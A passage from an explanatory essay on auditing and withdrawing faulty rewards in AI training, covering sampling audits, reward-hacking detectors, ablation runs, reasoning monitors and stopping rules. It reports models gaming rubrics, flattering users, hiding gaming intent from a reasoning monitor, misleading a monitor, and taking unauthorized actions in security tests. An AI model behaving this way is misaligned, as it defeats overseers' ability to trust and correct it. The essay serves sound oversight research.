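Auditors also need separate samples for different types of user and task, because a fault can be concentrated in one of them. OpenAI found two thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins in the 2.5 percent of responses that used the Nerdy personality. If a fault present in 0.5 percent of all answers were concentrated in the same way, it would affect about 13 percent of Nerdy answers. A general sample of 400 answers would include only about 10 Nerdy ones, but a separate sample of 100 Nerdy answers would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the fault. This works only if the auditors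 divide users and tasks in a way that isolates the fault, and they may not think of the right division.

AI models can do some of the auditing. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested how well language models could detect reward hacking in data from eleven public collections. Given one gamed and one normal example, the best model would rank the gamed one as more suspicious about 96 percent of the time, and the worst about 82 percent. But the four strongest models did worse on two of the collections, and the paper identifies AI agents that use tools over many turns as the area most in need of work. A developer that relies on such a detector therefore needs to know how accurate it is on each type of task.

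Companies have described audits that followed a complaint or a suspicious result, but they do not seem to publish routine error rates for the graders they use in training.

### Training again without one reward

Researchers could compare hospital waits in England and Scotland only because the two governments had chosen different policies. A developer can create such a comparison by training the same model twice and changing one reward between runs.

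Meta did this with the heart reward. It trained three versions of its chatbot that differed only in the weight on that reward, assigned live users to them at random, and collected at least a million requests for each.

| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
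| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because nothing else differed, the heart reward very probably caused these changes. The estimate of the smaller gain in hearts is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. Han and colleagues found that hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, so the average understates how much the chatbot changed for people who used it for company.

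OpenAI tested the changes in its GPT-4o update separately before combining them. Removing one change at a time from the finished combination might have exposed the flattery. In the earlier example with invented scores, undoing either change would have made the frank answer win again. This test fails when either of two rewards can produce the same fault alone, because removing one leaves the other in place.

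Computing time also limits these experiments. Each round of Meta's reinforcement learning used 256 advanced chips for one or two days. A company with ten rewards would need 11 runs to test the full set and then remove each reward in turn, and 1,024 runs to test every combination.

### Where AI training is easier to check

A developer can log every answer and repeat a training run with one thing changed. The English police inspectors could not recover reports that had left no record, and nobody can repeat a year of policing in New York under a different commissioner. The model being trained also has no career that depends on its score, though the developer's staff may still want to defend a launch.

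Complete logs help only if someone searches them well. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of security tests for break-ins by its models. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, one of which included a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found no other incident as serious. A subtler fault, with no web address to search for, would be harder to find among so many records.

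Developers can also change the target much more often than a health service can. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues randomly dropped about 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. This reduced the decline in the stronger grader's score but did not prevent it. In the largest science run, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when they kept all the criteria, 18.0 points when they dropped 30 percent, and 16.4 points when they dropped 50 percent.

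A developer can plant a fault to test whether its checks detect it, which would be harder to justify in a police audit, where it would mean deliberately falsifying crime reports. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to a grader, and an automated detector that looks for the resulting gaming in the training outputs.

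### Where AI training is harder to check

Training can find and spread a trick faster than people do. Yang and colleagues note that many rubric criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across requests. A model that learns to start every answer with a bulleted summary can meet that criterion everywhere, whatever the answer contains. Jackson and colleagues describe a pace of one release every five hours at Cursor. At that pace, a weekly audit could come after 33 releases.

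A second AI grader may also make the same mistakes as the first. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the different kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Even a monitor that does not grade answers can be misled. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the most worrying of the break-ins, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Using graders from different companies may help, but people still need to judge some of the answers.

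A check also stops being independent once it becomes part of the reward. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor detected gaming by reading models' reasoning. When the researchers used the monitor in training, models learned to keep gaming the task without revealing their intent in their reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) warns that a detector used as a training penalty can drift and may then misclassify later gaming.

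Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8 percent of one model's reasoning traces to the reward and went unnoticed for a long time. When Anthropic later built a monitor for its training tasks, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

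A check can become less reliable even when it is kept out of the reward. If a company trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on an outside test, part of that version's lead may come from errors in the test. A developer therefore needs at least one check that it doesn't use to train models or to choose among them.

### Who may withdraw a reward, and on what evidence

Just before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's managers had to weigh good test results against some testers' feeling that the model's behavior was slightly off. Other organizations kept distorted metrics partly because the people who could drop them would have had to admit failure. A developer could avoid some of these problems by deciding before training who may withdraw a reward, what evidence they need and how soon they must act. Preferably, that person's own success should not depend on the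 launch. The developer should also assign someone to keep the checks running, because checks can lapse, as they did when Washington's police closed their review unit and never replaced it.

Developers have started setting rules in advance for pausing a model's work. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

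These measures respond to dangerous actions, which may be unrelated to a grader's accuracy. They suggest that companies can stop training when they are worried enough, but no developer seems to have published a rule for withdrawing a single reward.

Such a rule could respond to a falling outside score, as EvalStop does in simulations. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They have the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The researchers made this comparison after the runs had finished, so they have not yet tested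 the signal as a stopping rule.

Bajaj proposes "failure budgets" that limit a system's failures according to how much harm a mistake could do. A system that helps decide on loans or medical care could have one failure per 1,000 requests, a customer service chatbot five, and an experimental system 100. A critical failure counts as three points and a minor one as half a point. The proposal is untested and concerns AI systems in use, not rewards in training. The paper's main worked example contains an error. By the paper's formula, a loan system with 5 points of failures in 100,000 requests has used 5 percent of its budget, but the example shows 50 percent and a warning.

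### The cost of false alarms

Stopping a large run is expensive. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold while the company studied signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing it covered. A false alarm can also lead staff to remove a useful reward. If alarms are usually wrong, staff may start to ignore the correct ones, as some at Anthropic did.

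The audit of 400 answers shows how the choice of rule affects this problem. Suppose the grader's usual error rate is 3 percent and the developer wants to know whether it has doubled to 6 percent.

| Rule for withdrawing the reward | Chance of a false alarm at 3% | Chance of catching a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 or more errors in one sample | 0.12% | 53% |
| 19 or more errors in one sample | 3.5% | 88% |
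| 19 or more errors, then again in a second sample | 0.12% | 77% |

Requiring 24 errors for an alarm would miss a true doubling almost half the time. A limit of 19 catches far more, but a company that audited 50 types of task every week would get nearly two false alarms a week. If it confirmed each alarm with a second sample, it would get a false alarm about every 16 weeks. The second sample adds little work because auditors draw it only after an alarm.

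These figures assume that the samples are random and the usual error rate is known. If the usual rate for one type of task is really 4 percent, that type will set off many more alarms. The confirmation rule is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real training runs.

Confirmation takes time, so a developer could pause training after the first alarm and stop using the reward only after a second alarm confirms it. If the first alarm proves false, training can resume from the last saved version, and the developer has lost only time. If the fault is real, the developer may have to return to a version saved before it appeared, because a model can keep a behavior after the reward for it is removed.

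Experienced testers may notice a fault that no existing test measures, such as a model becoming too flattering. If three of them report it, the company could require a new sample and have judges check it specifically for flattery, without letting the testers withdraw the reward themselves. The company could try this rule on records of earlier runs, including some with known faults, and count how often it would have stopped a good run or let a bad one continue.
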